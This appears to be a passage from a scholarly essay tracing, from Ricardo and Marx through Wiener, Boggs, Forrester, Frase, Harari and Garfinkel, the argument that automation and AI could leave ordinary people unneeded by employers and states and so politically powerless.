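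Ricardo also discussed what happens when a state no longer needs men to fight. War creates a demand for soldiers and sailors on top of the usual demand for labor. When it ends, these men become "redundant," compete for other work and bring wages down. Freni and Salvadori suggest that Ricardo had watched this happen after 1815, when Britain reduced its army and fleet and the number of the poor increased. Ricardo considered only the men's wages, but Scheve and Stasavage's work on conscription raises the question of whether the government also did less for them once it no longer needed them to fight.

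### The letter of June 30, 1821

Ricardo's new chapter dismayed McCulloch. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) describes the letters he and Ricardo exchanged that June. McCulloch complained that nothing could do political economy more harm than an economist of the highest reputation abandoning his opinions, and that Ricardo's example was no different from Sismondi's. He mainly objected that machines make goods cheaper, so customers buy more and somebody hires the displaced workers.

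McCulloch later pushed Ricardo's reasoning to an extreme, much as Sismondi had. Suppose a manufacturer with £10,000 of capital makes a profit of £1,000 a year, and replaces all his workers with a machine that hardly wears out. If he only wanted to keep his profit, he would be content to produce £1,000 worth of cloth, an eleventh of his previous output. McCulloch thought no manufacturer would risk buying a machine for so little gain, and that in practice machines always increased total output. The history of weaving mostly bears him out. But his argument assumes that producing more cloth requires more workers, which is no longer true if the machine needs none.

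Ricardo had already considered that possibility in his June 30 reply to McCulloch, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. McCulloch had described a cotton manufacturer who used to keep 10,000 of every 100,000 yards and now had an everlasting machine that made his 10,000 yards by itself. Ricardo conceded that cotton might become more expensive for a while, until the high profits attracted more capital, but he insisted that the laborers would suffer. If machinery could do all the work that labor now did, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labour," and nobody could claim anything to consume unless he was a capitalist who could buy or hire a machine.

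This closely describes what labor-replacing AI would do to people without property. Ricardo did not connect it with his earlier writing on net revenue. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages to deduct, so all revenue except the cost of replacing the machines would be net revenue. A treasury funded from it would lose nothing if everyone without capital left the country. Ricardo had stated, four years apart, both economic ideas needed to conclude that firms and the tax collector could stop needing people.

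Ricardo did not expect production without workers, and he wrote in his published chapter that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men." Nor did he think that political rights depended on economic usefulness. When he wrote about reforming Parliament, his test for extending the vote was whether people had an interest in overturning the rights of property.

### Marx copies both passages

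Marx copied Ricardo's passage about ten or twelve million inhabitants and Sismondi's about the king into the notebooks that became the *Economic & Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, first published in 1932. His editors trace the whole paragraph containing them to an 1840 book by the French writer Eugène Buret. The paragraph's harshest line, that for Ricardo men are nothing and the product everything, may therefore be Buret's rather than Marx's.

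Marx's own remarks in these notebooks are more directly about leverage. He wrote that the capitalist can live longer without the worker than the worker can without the capitalist, which is Muthoo's point about staying power. He also complained that economists consider a worker only while he is working, and leave him the rest of the time to doctors, the criminal law and the overseer of the poorhouse. This complaint is relevant to what happens to people whom nobody employs, but Marx was criticizing economists, not predicting how governments would behave.

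By the early 1860s, Marx was defending Ricardo. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he praised Ricardo for stating the aims of capitalist production "consistently and ruthlessly" and mocked the philanthropists who had denounced him. Marx agreed that capitalists want a larger surplus and will accept a smaller total product to get it. He saw no use in blaming Ricardo for describing a real system in which workers are only a means of production.

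### The Fragment on Machines

Marx described production with hardly any workers in 1858, in a passage now called the Fragment on Machines. It is part of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks first printed in 1939. In the industry he describes, people stand beside the machinery to watch over and regulate it instead of making the product themselves. Output then depends less on how many hours they work than on science and the general state of knowledge.

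Marx didn't think capitalism could survive production without workers. He believed that profit comes from the part of workers' labor that they aren't paid for. Suppose workers always add twice as much value as they get in wages. A firm that spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages makes a profit of £50. If it spends £90 on machines and materials and only £10 on wages, it makes £10, and if it employs nobody it makes nothing. Competition pushes each firm to use less labor even though, on this theory, the total profit of all firms depends on it. In the Fragment, Marx argues more generally that once labor is no longer the main source of wealth, working time can't measure what things are worth, and an economy based on exchanging goods at those values breaks down. People would then need to work very little and could use their free time to develop their abilities.

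Marx thought automation would ruin the owners' system too, so he did not expect a lasting class of unneeded people under secure owners. This is his sharpest disagreement with Drago and Laine, who expect the owners to do extremely well.

They have the better argument on this point. Few economists now accept that profit can come only from labor. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power keep receiving income however small labor's contribution becomes, and anyone who owned scarce land or energy could charge rent for it in an economy without workers. In his letter, Ricardo also assumes that capitalists would keep their claim to the goods. Even if markets broke down, people who controlled the machines and the police might not need markets to stay in charge.

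The Fragment also makes it harder to see how workers would take over. The crowded factories that unite them in *Capital* would be nearly empty. A few attendants watching machines might still be able to stop production, but the millions of unemployed would have no work to withhold. Marx says that the workers must take control of the surplus themselves, but he does not explain what would enable them to do it at that stage.

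He also assumed that the knowledge built into machines would come from humans, so society would still depend on what people knew and discovered. An AI that also did the research would remove that dependence.

### The six elements

Ricardo, Sismondi and Marx could not have cited modern rentier states, because Mahdavy did not describe them until 1970. The table covers the other five elements.

| | Ricardo | Sismondi | Marx in the Fragment |
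|---|---|---|---|
| People are unnecessary to firms | Yes, as a hypothetical case in the 1821 letter | Yes, as an absurdity | Nearly, but machines need attendants and human science |
| People are unnecessary to states | Partly, for taxes but not for service | Yes, by implication | No |
| Political standing depends on being needed | No | No | No |
| Ordinary incentives suffice | Yes | Yes, for the machines of his time | Yes |
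| The loss is permanent | No, new savings create new jobs | Not discussed | No, capitalism breaks down |

Of the three, Sismondi goes furthest in imagining a state without people, because his king, alone on an island, has no taxpayers, soldiers or clerks. But Sismondi described this in a single mocking sentence and didn't explain how a real government might come to do without them.

There is a simple historical reason why these critiques did not link the need for workers to workers' political standing. In 1821 only a small minority of British men could vote, and trade unions were still illegal. Most British workingmen still could not vote when Marx wrote the Fragment, nine years before the 1867 reform. Most laborers who lost their wages to a machine therefore had few political rights to lose as well.

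## People without economic use: critics of automation from 1948 to 2000

By the late 1940s, most workers in the rich democracies could vote, many belonged to strong unions, and governments paid them pensions, so they had far more to lose than earlier workers. The first electronic computers had also appeared, which made it easier to imagine machines replacing human judgment as well as physical labor. Over the next half century, several critics concluded that employers would soon have no use for large numbers of people. A few also asked what would then protect those people from the powerful.

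### Norbert Wiener's warning to the unions

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage of his book on the subject, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because a man with a pick and shovel can't live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He predicted that computers connected to sensors and motors would also devalue the brain, at least for its simpler decisions. A person of average ability or less would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy."

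Wiener expected skilled scientists and administrators to remain in demand, but he described perhaps half of the population as unnecessary to employers, which goes well beyond displacement. He compared automatic machines to slave labor, because anyone who competes with slaves has to accept a slave's terms. In Korinek and Stiglitz's 2018 model, wages likewise fall toward the cost of running the machines.

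In August 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, after a large company had asked him for advice on automatic controls (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949). Wiener said he had turned the company down, but that others would soon have the same ideas. He foresaw "the factory without employees" and guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if there was a war. He suggested that the unions help produce the machines and keep the profits for labor, but said he would also support suppressing the ideas altogether if Reuther preferred that.

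Time magazine, reporting on a dinner where Wiener spoke, wrote that he expected the armed services to take enormous numbers of men in a war and factories to replace them with machines. Because the machines would be cheaper, they would keep the jobs when the men came home. In this scenario, employers learn to do without workers because the state needs them so badly as soldiers.

Reuther replied quickly and later met Wiener, but *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to labor never produced the joint planning he wanted. Wiener had found union officials sympathetic but trained only to handle disputes over pay and conditions.

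He also feared that cybernetics would help concentrate power, which he thought always ends up with the most unscrupulous people. But he didn't say they would gain it because they no longer needed everyone else. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he even expected automation to hurt many owners by causing a depression that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" and might ruin the industries that had automated. The owners Drago and Laine describe do much better, because they find other customers.

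Wiener came closer to Kulveit and colleagues when he warned against leaving decisions to machines whose principles nobody had examined. He applied the same warning to corporations, armies and government offices, which he called machines of flesh and blood. He did not argue, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that relying on human staff restrains such organizations. In the second edition (1954), he wrote that two meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic.

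### An income without a job

On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum signed by more than two dozen people, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. It described simultaneous revolutions in production, weapons and human rights, but was mainly about production. The signers called the combination of computers and self-regulating machines "cybernation."

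The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that people get the right to consume through jobs, so as machines take over production, people without jobs can't buy what the machines could make. Factories then stand idle while families need their goods. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It quoted Willard Wirtz, the secretary of labor, who feared that permanently excluding millions from economic life would create "a human slag heap."

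The committee's political conclusion was almost the opposite of the current one. It thought that freedom from dull work would leave people free "to become citizens," and that abundance would give democracy a sound economic base. Drago and Laine would ask why a government should keep paying people from whom it gets nothing. The committee seems to have assumed that voters could simply insist on the payments. It did see that ordinary market forces might lead to misery and perhaps political chaos, but it blamed a lack of planning.

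The memorandum also begins an argument about states but does not develop it. Its signers believed that nuclear weapons had made war useless for settling conflicts, and they estimated that military and space spending directly employed six to eight million Americans. A government that agreed war was useless would need fewer soldiers and arms workers. The committee worried about the lost jobs but not about what those people could still demand from the government.

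The government also paid for much of the new technology. *Automation and the State*, a Commentary article by one of the signers, reported that the government had funded two thirds of the $16 billion spent on research and development in 1962–63, and that the president's economic advisers considered encouraging innovation one of its duties.

### James Boggs and the strike nobody would notice

Two of the signers thought the memorandum's program of public works belonged to the age of scarcity. One was James Boggs, a Black autoworker from Alabama. Boggs had worked in a Chrysler plant in Detroit for more than two decades when he published *The American Revolution* in 1963, as The Brooklyn Rail's *Nowhere to Go* (2017) recounts. The book, now part of the collection *Pages from a Black Radical's Notebook* (2011), includes a chapter, "The Outsiders," that has much in common with the current disempowerment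 argument.

Boggs reports that as Chrysler workers walked out in the fall of 1961, they were telling one another, "This could be a long strike because the company don't ..." The company had plenty of cars in storage. Boggs thought only workers in war industries, particularly missile plants, could be sure anybody would miss them if they went on strike.

Like the Coal Board's stockpile of coal, Chrysler's unsold cars could protect it from a strike only until they ran out, so it would have needed its workers again before long. But Boggs took the strike as an early sign of a permanent change. He predicted that within a few years human beings would be as obsolete in production as the mule.

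Boggs was most interested in people who had never had a job and, he believed, never would. They had no employer to strike against and no union, and he did not expect employed workers to help them. In *The Challenge of Automation*, another chapter of the book, he writes that workers who had to choose between overtime and solidarity with the unemployed usually took the overtime. In his own plant, he had watched the union fail to bring the two groups together, as Marx had hoped unions would.

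Boggs saw that workers were losing the method that had won them the social reforms of the previous hundred years, which was to struggle over work. He wrote that union militants clung to it because they had not found another. He also asked what the powerful might do with people they couldn't use. He thought nuclear weapons had made it too dangerous to get rid of surplus workers through war, as some people said capitalism did, and there was "no Siberia" to send them to. He wanted society to separate the right to live from work completely. As a first step, companies would start layoffs with their longest-serving workers, on full pay, and young people who had never worked would get a weekly check.

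Boggs (1966), in *The Negro and Cybernation*, drew a hopeful political conclusion. He argued that owners have less control over people outside production than over their workers, because they can't threaten to fire someone who never worked for them. Black Americans had spent generations at the bottom of industry, and now, as he put it, there was no bottom left inside it. He thought this gave them the motive and the freedom to take political power. He also expected machines to make white workers obsolete later.

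In the 1967 essay *Black Power*, Boggs added that the government had to feed these "expendable" people to reduce the risk of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson describe this kind of power, and Eibl and Hertog think it explains Oman's clinics. The threat of revolt depends on people being able to rebel, and Boggs had no reason at the time to consider cheap surveillance and armed drones.

He also thought the state still needed Black Americans. In *The City Is the Black Man's Land* (Boggs and Boggs 1966), he and his wife, the philosopher Grace Lee Boggs, call Black Americans' labor "socially unnecessary" but complain that cities taxed them heavily and that white draft boards sent them to Vietnam. The essay reprints a statement from a Black Power conference that makes the old bargain explicit: "We pay for these officials. We should run them." People whose taxes fund a government still have some economic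 leverage over it, even if no factory will hire them.

Boggs and Boggs thought only two outcomes were possible. Either Black people would be exterminated or forced onto reservations, or they would govern the big cities themselves. Something like the second happened when Cleveland and Gary elected Black mayors in 1967, Newark in 1970 and Detroit in 1973. But employers and better-off residents had been leaving Detroit since the 1950s, taking their taxable income with them. In 2013, Michigan's governor gave most of the elected city government's powers to an emergency manager, who took the city into bankruptcy. Boggs and Boggs had warned that a city couldn't carry out their program without defeating the national power structure. Detroit's residents could still vote, but they had little leverage over employers who could leave or a state government that could overrule them.

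Other Black activists in Detroit disputed the premise. The League of Revolutionary Black Workers, which organized in the car plants in the late 1960s, said that companies often replaced two white men with one Black man and called it automation. In its view, the companies needed Black workers as much as ever and were working them harder. The League's history supports this view, because the League began with a 1968 wildcat strike that stopped production at a Chrysler plant.

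### Sidney Willhelm and the comparison with Native Americans

Sidney Willhelm, a white sociologist in Buffalo, agreed with Boggs about the economics but had much less hope. He and Edwin Powell wrote in 1964 that if Black Americans disappeared tomorrow, they would "hardly be missed." Restrepo made the same claim about everyone in a 2025 paper.

Willhelm (1970) expanded the article into a book, *Who needs the Negro?* The best-known passage says that automation moves Black Americans from a state of oppression "into one of uselessness," and that white people no longer need to exploit them and will find it easier and easier to disregard them. *What's a Human Worth in a Workless World?* (1995), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the passage at length.

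Willhelm supported this by comparing how white settlers treated Native Americans and Africans. Settlers wanted Native Americans' land but mostly had little use for their labor, so they killed them or drove them onto reservations. They enslaved Africans for their labor, which gave settlers a reason to keep them alive. If machines made Black labor worthless, he argued, Black Americans would lose the protection their usefulness had given them and might face the same fate as Native Americans. Sixteen years later, Willhelm (1986) was still raising this possibility, giving *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* the subtitle "A Prelude to Genocide?"

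Willhelm's argument links people's treatment directly to being needed, which neither Wiener nor the committee did. It also shows that being needed may do little for people beyond helping them survive. By Willhelm's own account, enslaved people had a better chance of survival than Native Americans because they were needed, but they had no rights. Kulveit and colleagues' absolute disempowerment concerns survival, so Willhelm's comparison supports that part of their argument better than it supports the claim that people gain votes and schools by being useful.

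The comparison has weaknesses. Disease killed far more Native Americans than any policy did, and early colonists in several places did enslave them. Settlers also gained land by removing Native Americans from it. An owner of automatic factories gains much less by removing the unemployed, unless they are costly to support or occupy land he can use. Indifference seems more likely, and Willhelm often wrote as if he expected it.

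Willhelm didn't think legal equality would help much. Congress had passed the main civil rights laws just as machines were replacing the South's cotton pickers, and he thought the country could obey such laws and still neglect Black Americans. An employer who gives everybody the same test can turn away people from bad schools without breaking the law. This is again the difference between having a right and having leverage. But the laws did a good deal more than he expected. Black southerners used them to vote and to get jobs in textile mills that had refused to hire them.

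The Los Angeles Times article treats later events as confirming Willhelm's argument. By 1995, one in three Black men in their twenties was in prison, on probation or on parole, and the article blames a society that no longer needed their labor. Some of its evidence is shaky. It says that Black unemployment had reached 12% by 1964, but official figures show that rate in 1961, a recession year, and a rate under 10% by 1964. Harsher sentencing and drug laws also filled the prisons, and Congress and the states could have chosen not to pass them.

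Later events fit Willhelm less well. The imprisonment rate of Black Americans fell by about a third between 2006 and 2018, although factories were employing fewer people. Black unemployment dropped below 5% in the spring of 2023, the lowest on record. A group that Willhelm considered permanently useless had found work, mostly in services. He was wrong that the loss of demand for their work would be permanent, but neglect and mass imprisonment did great harm in the meantime, so he was right to worry about how a country might treat people whose labor it valued less.

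### Viviane Forrester on something worse than exploitation

Forrester, a French novelist and critic, applied the idea to everybody in her essay *L'horreur économique* (1996), translated as *The Economic Horror*. The essay won a major French literary prize and sold hundreds of thousands of copies while more than a tenth of the French workforce was unemployed.

She wrote that politicians kept promising to bring back jobs that no longer existed, and that employers and officials made the unemployed feel ashamed for failing to find them. She thought "unemployment" was the wrong word because it suggests a gap between jobs. Computers had removed the need for much of the work, and companies could move the rest to wherever labor was cheapest. She thought people were discovering that not being worth exploiting was worse than being exploited.

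Of these critics, Forrester comes closest to the current argument when she explains why this was dangerous. She wrote that, however barbaric history had been, human beings as a whole had always been protected because the people in power could not run the world or make a profit without them. Now, for the first time, the few who held power no longer needed the mass of humanity. Drago and Laine make the same claim in economic terms when they describe powerful actors' incentives, as do Kulveit and colleagues with their concept of implicit alignment, though with more attention to how it works.

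She also feared that exploitation would lead to exclusion, and exclusion to elimination. She wrote that nobody in a democracy would dare to say openly that many living people were surplus, but that a totalitarian regime might, and one already had. On this account, democracy is the last protection. She did not explain whether democracy would survive once people had lost their guarantee, which is the question the current argument is meant to answer.

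Forrester's book has little economics in it. She doesn't distinguish between "not needed in France at French wages" and "not needed anywhere." If a company closes a factory in Lille and opens one in Morocco, it still needs workers, and the Moroccan workers may gain some leverage as the French workers lose theirs. Her evidence that people were no longer needed was mostly high unemployment, which can have many other causes, including the high interest rates France maintained to prepare for the euro.

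French workers had also just shown how much the country needed them. In November and December 1995, railway and other public-sector workers struck for about three weeks against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's plans. Paris had almost no public transport, and Juppé dropped his changes to their pensions. The strikers had this leverage because their jobs mattered. Forrester was writing about people without such jobs, but she presented the position of this minority as that of all humanity.

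She offered no program, but she wanted readers to stop believing that full employment would return and to refuse to be ashamed, which she considered the beginning of resistance.

### Bill Joy's quotation

The most complete early statement of what an elite might do with unneeded people came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was troubled to learn who had written it.

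The passage describes what could happen if machines could do all work better than people. If an elite controls the machines, the masses become "a useless burden on the system." A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a kinder one might reduce the birth rate or keep everybody comfortable and occupied with hobbies. Alternatively, people might hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complex to run without them. The first possibility closely matches what Drago and Laine say about owners, and the second closely matches the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

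But the passage does not explain why governments had treated people tolerably before. It never mentions taxes, soldiers or officials, and it makes people's fate depend entirely on the elite's character. Joy himself soon moved on to other dangers, chiefly engineered diseases and self-replicating machines, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

### How much of the argument they had

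None of these writers used rentier states as evidence, although Willhelm and Forrester wrote after Mahdavy. The table compares their positions on the other five elements.

| | Unnecessary to firms | Unnecessary to states | Political standing depends on being needed | Ordinary incentives suffice | The loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Yes, for people of average ability or less | No, a war would take them as soldiers | No | Yes | Unclear, he also called it a transition |
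| Triple Revolution | Nearly | No | No, less work would improve democracy | Yes | For jobs, but not for incomes |
| Boggs | Yes | No, cities taxed them and the army drafted them | Partly, but revolt could replace strikes | Yes | For jobs, but not for power |
| Willhelm | Yes, for Black Americans | Not worked out | Yes, even their survival | Partly, racism decided who suffered | Yes |
| Forrester | Yes | By implication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
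| Passage in Joy's essay | Yes | By implication | By implication | Yes | Yes |

These critics are consistently weakest on states. Forrester wrote about the few who hold power without distinguishing a company that no longer needs workers from a government that no longer needs taxpayers and soldiers. Boggs did distinguish them, and he reached a different conclusion because he saw that the government was still taking taxes and soldiers from people whom industry had rejected.

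### What happened to the forecasts

The predictions of mass unemployment were wrong, and some were proved wrong very quickly. Time reported the forecast by Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, in its account of the dinner where Wiener spoke.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949: mass unemployment perhaps within two years of a war | The Korean War began in 1950, and American unemployment was about 3% in 1952 |
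| Wiener, 1949: otherwise a crisis in ten to twenty years | Unemployment peaked at 6.7% in 1961 and fell to 3.5% in 1969 |
| Gulick, about 1950: machines replace 7.5 million workers in ten years | American factories employed more people in 1960 than in 1950 |
| Triple Revolution, 1964: hardly any new private jobs | Private employers added about nine million jobs by 1969 |
| Boggs, 1963: people as obsolete as mules within a few years | The number of Americans at work roughly doubled by 2000 |
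| Forrester, 1996: the jobs are not coming back | France gained more than 1.5 million jobs by 2001 |

The war forecast is the least fair test, because Wiener had in mind a world war with mobilization on that scale. The committee's mistake was to treat weak private hiring between 1957 and 1962 as a trend. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs on its own, but those years included two recessions. A tax cut in 1964 and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, and companies started hiring again.

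A national commission that Johnson appointed, with Reuther among its members, reached much the same diagnosis in 1966. It blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak demand and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people whom employers wouldn't hire. Congress enacted neither on the scale the commission proposed. Congress had already set up a retraining program in 1962. About 600,000 people completed it, but a 1968 report found no evidence that the program had noticeably lowered unemployment.

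Unemployment rates can leave out people who have given up looking for work. One reader of *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* pointed out that the share of American men in the labor force fell from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70% by the early 2010s. The author replied that many more men were students or retired by then, and that women's participation had risen by about 25 percentage points. Some men did permanently lose their place in the economy, but employers overall had more workers than ever.

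These failed predictions count against the premise about work as it stood at the time. They are also a good reason to distrust predicted dates, including those in Drago and Laine's story of a company that starts replacing its junior staff by 2030. Intelligent people made this prediction repeatedly for fifty years, usually during or soon after a period of high unemployment, and each time they mistook displacement for something larger.

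They don't refute the political claim, which is about what happens if people become unnecessary. Employers never stopped needing most people, so nobody could observe how governments would treat a population that wasn't needed. For the same reason, Forrester's admirers can't say that events have supported her. The closest thing to a test is the treatment of particular groups, such as unemployed young men in Detroit, but they lived among a majority that was still needed.

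The critics may have been only early, depending on what the machines can do. The machines Wiener described could take over "judgments of a low level," and he did not expect to see them in the corner grocery or garage. They could not learn the new jobs that growth created, so people took those jobs. The current argument assumes AI that can learn new jobs as well. The reader who pointed to the falling share of men in the labor force also compared people to horses, which once had plenty of work and are now mostly pets. The history of horses shows why a long run of failed predictions can mislead. Railroads replaced the stagecoach, but they also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses were needed to cart them from there. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing for decades and reached about 26 million around 1915. Then trucks and tractors took over the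 carting and plowing, and by 1960 only about three million were left. The comparison is limited because people can vote and horses could not, and the history of horses doesn't show whether people would be able to use that power.

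## Unnecessary to states as well: forerunners from 2011 to 2022

Most of the postwar critics said little about governments. Between 2011 and 2022, several writers argued that states, as well as employers, might stop needing ordinary people. Most of them were thinking about the state's need for soldiers rather than taxpayers.

### Owners who fear the people they don't need

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine Jacobin, published the essay *Four Futures* there in 2011 and expanded it into a book in 2016. He knew how often people had wrongly predicted the end of work, and on his blog he calls the fear that robots will take all our jobs "a hardy perennial." In the essay he assumes that machines can do all the work and asks what kind of society would follow. His answer depends on whether resources are plentiful and whether an elite controls them.

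| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| People are equal | Communism | Socialism |
| An elite is in control | Rentism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, machines can copy any object, and the elite lives on license fees for the designs. It doesn't need people as workers but still needs them as customers, who can pay the fees only if they have an income. Owners as a group would gain from a tax that gave everybody money to spend, but each owner would rather the others paid it. Frase doesn't discuss oil states, which don't have this problem because they sell mostly to foreigners.

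Exterminism is closer to the argument about AI. Under capitalism, Frase writes, owners and workers have opposing interests but depend on each other. With automation, owners no longer need workers. The poor are then useless to the rich but still dangerous, because they might seize what the rich own. The rich could buy them off with welfare, but Frase thinks this encourages further demands, as he believes employers found after the Second World War. The rich could also retreat to guarded enclaves, but the guards might fail one day, which leaves killing the poor as the remaining option. In the book, Frase calls the poor of such a world "merely a danger and an inconvenience," a line Szetela quotes in a review.

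The last step is the least convincing if fear is the only motive. An elite with enough force to kill everyone outside its walls could usually protect itself without killing them. Scarcity is a stronger motive, because even harmless people use land, water and energy that the rich may want. Willhelm's comparison with Native Americans depends on the same motive.

Frase explains this by class interest. Ordinary competition drives automation, but the rich then decide what to do with everyone else. He treats the government as more or less the property of the rich, so he doesn't ask what it would lose without taxpayers. He does discuss guard labor, the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev's term for the work of protecting property and enforcing claims to it. A lucky few might keep such jobs, though surveillance drones could take over some of the work.

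Reviewers mostly complained about what the book leaves out. Szetela objects that it spends little time on the struggles that might bring about the better futures. *Four Futures: Life After Capitalism, by Peter Frase*, a review on a Ramapo College website, mentions complaints about unanswered questions and notes that Frase never claimed to have the answers. The essay similarly describes the four societies as simplified types that real history would blur. This is a reasonable defense of the categories, but it doesn't answer Szetela, because if politics decides between socialism and extermination, we need to know how people without economic leverage could win.

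Frase thinks they might still win under rentism, which lasts only while most people accept it as legitimate. Exterminism would leave nobody to recover.

### Needing people and fearing them

Noah Smith, an American economist and blogger, separated these two sources of power more clearly. *The end of labor* (2013), published in The Atlantic, opens with a student asking whether it is "efficient" for one person to own everything while everyone else dies. The professor has to say yes, because economists call an outcome efficient when no further trade could benefit both sides, and the others have nothing to trade.

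In extracts included in a blog post, *New Atlantic column* (2013), Smith writes that inequality had been manageable because most people are born with something valuable, the ability to work and learn. If machines reduce the value of that ability, people need another asset. According to a summary by Wolfgang Müller, Smith proposed giving everybody a portfolio of capital, with light restrictions to protect them from their own bad decisions.

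Smith (2014) later explained that The Atlantic had chosen the title and that he had meant to express uncertainty. Even if machines don't do all the work, the "end of labor" could mean that demand for different skills becomes so unequal that small obstacles to changing jobs leave huge numbers unemployed, or that the share of income going to capital keeps rising.

The Atlantic essay was about income. In a 2014 essay for the business site Quartz, Smith turned to force and predicted that drones would cause an upheaval not seen for 700 years. In his account, nobles who had trained all their lives dominated medieval battles. Guns let a farmer with a few weeks' training kill a noble, so rulers came to depend on raising and motivating large armies of ordinary people. Smith argued that cheap autonomous drones would end that dependence. The obvious remedy for unemployment, taxing the rich to support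 the poor, could also fail, because rich people with their own drone armies could refuse to pay. Smith thought this loss of the rich's fear would be worse for everyone else than no longer being needed by them.

In the first section's worked example, AI lets the ruler take in 990 a year without his citizens' cooperation. Suppose they still have a one in ten chance of overthrowing him this year. Counting only this year's income, he would pay up to 99 to remove that risk, more than double the 40 they received when he needed their work. If drones reduce the chance to one in a thousand, he would pay only about 1. Automating work alone could therefore make the ruler willing to pay more to prevent a revolt, because he has more to lose. Citizens lose this protection only when he can also automate his army and police.

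Smith's history is too simple. Swiss foot soldiers with pikes were beating mounted nobles before guns mattered much, and Europeans fought with guns for centuries before most of them could vote. A ruler can also need a mass army without giving it any say, as Napoleon did. But the claim about drones doesn't depend on this history. It requires only that ordinary people lose whatever ability they now have to resist by force or refuse to fight. Smith attributes this loss to both technical change and the rich wanting to avoid taxes. He thought that rule by drone armies could last forever because it would not depend on anybody's opinion. He does not base his argument on oil states.

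### Harari on soldiers, workers and hospitals

In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that liberal ideas about the value of every individual succeeded partly because states that gave people rights got more motivated soldiers and more productive workers. He doubts it was a coincidence that France proclaimed universal rights in 1789 and called up the whole nation for war in 1793.

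Harari then argues that both uses are disappearing. Advanced armies once needed millions of men, but now need small numbers of experts with drones and computer programs. Algorithms may do most jobs better than people, because most jobs require intelligence but not consciousness. Liberals can still say that everyone has equal worth, but states and companies would no longer have a practical reason to act on that belief. He expected a large "useless class" that could not find work because it had nothing to offer.

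Harari's most concrete example is medicine. In 1914, Japan's rulers had good reason to vaccinate poor people and build sewers in the slums, because they wanted a strong army and economy. He suggests that elites who no longer need a healthy population may stop paying for public health and spend the money on improving themselves.

British history supports the first part of this. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, the army rejected many volunteers as unfit. In 1906, Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals, and in 1907 it required medical inspections of schoolchildren. But in 1965, the United States created Medicare, a public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over, the adults least likely to work or fight. As with pensions, military and economic usefulness can't be the whole explanation.

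In Harari's account, armies and companies adopt what works best, and elites then have less reason to spend money on everyone else. This can happen without a wicked ruler. He presents the outcome as a possibility and doesn't say whether people could recover from it. He uses oil to explain why war is still profitable in some regions, since an invader can seize an oil field but not the knowledge of Silicon Valley's engineers. He doesn't use oil states to show how rulers treat people they don't need.

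In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, Harari added that the masses of the twentieth century had turned their vital role in the economy into political power. He thought struggling against irrelevance would be much harder than struggling against exploitation, which is close to Forrester's view.

Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist, harshly criticized Harari in *Current Affairs* in 2022. She accused him of sacrificing science to storytelling and listed errors, many of them about biology. Mistakes about animal behavior don't weaken his claim about armies and rights, but her criticism of his method is relevant, because in *Homo Deus* he often supports a broad historical claim with one or two vivid examples. Scheve and Stasavage's data on taxes provide better evidence for part of his argument than he does.

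### Democracy as a passing phase

Other writers focused more on why elites tolerate elections. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* argues that democracy is unlikely to survive the loss of the middle class, because elites would have too much to lose from policies that helped a growing lower class. *An overview of arguments for concern about automation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, contrasts scattered farmers, who could hardly strike without starving, with the factory workers on whom industrial elites depended.

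Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives the fullest version of this reasoning in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). He begins by noting that states have existed for about 5,000 years, nearly all of them as dictatorships, and that democracy has been spreading for only about 200 years. Many trends of that length have reversed. Several Greek cities were nearly democracies for a few centuries before dictatorship returned. Europeans began hunting witches in the sixteenth century and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth.

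He then uses Acemoglu and Robinson's work on why elites share power to ask whether something about modern economies explains the change. The table sets out his answer.

| | Farming economy | Industrial economy | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What elites fear from voters | Dividing up the land, which is easy to do | Moderate taxes, since seizing factories is disruptive and owners can invest elsewhere | Heavy taxes on investment income, because most people live on welfare |
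| What elites gain from educating people | Little | More productive workers | Nothing |
| How ordinary people can apply pressure | Few ways, as they live far apart | Strikes, urban crowds and refusal to serve in mass armies | Hardly any, if machines also work, fight and control crowds |

Garfinkel describes the industrial period as favorable to democracy, unlike the periods before and after it. Democracy could decline without any ruler planning it, because automation changes what elites stand to gain and lose, and they respond. Garfinkel warns readers not to trust any theory of democratization too much, but he put the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years at about four in five, assuming that people and states still exist.

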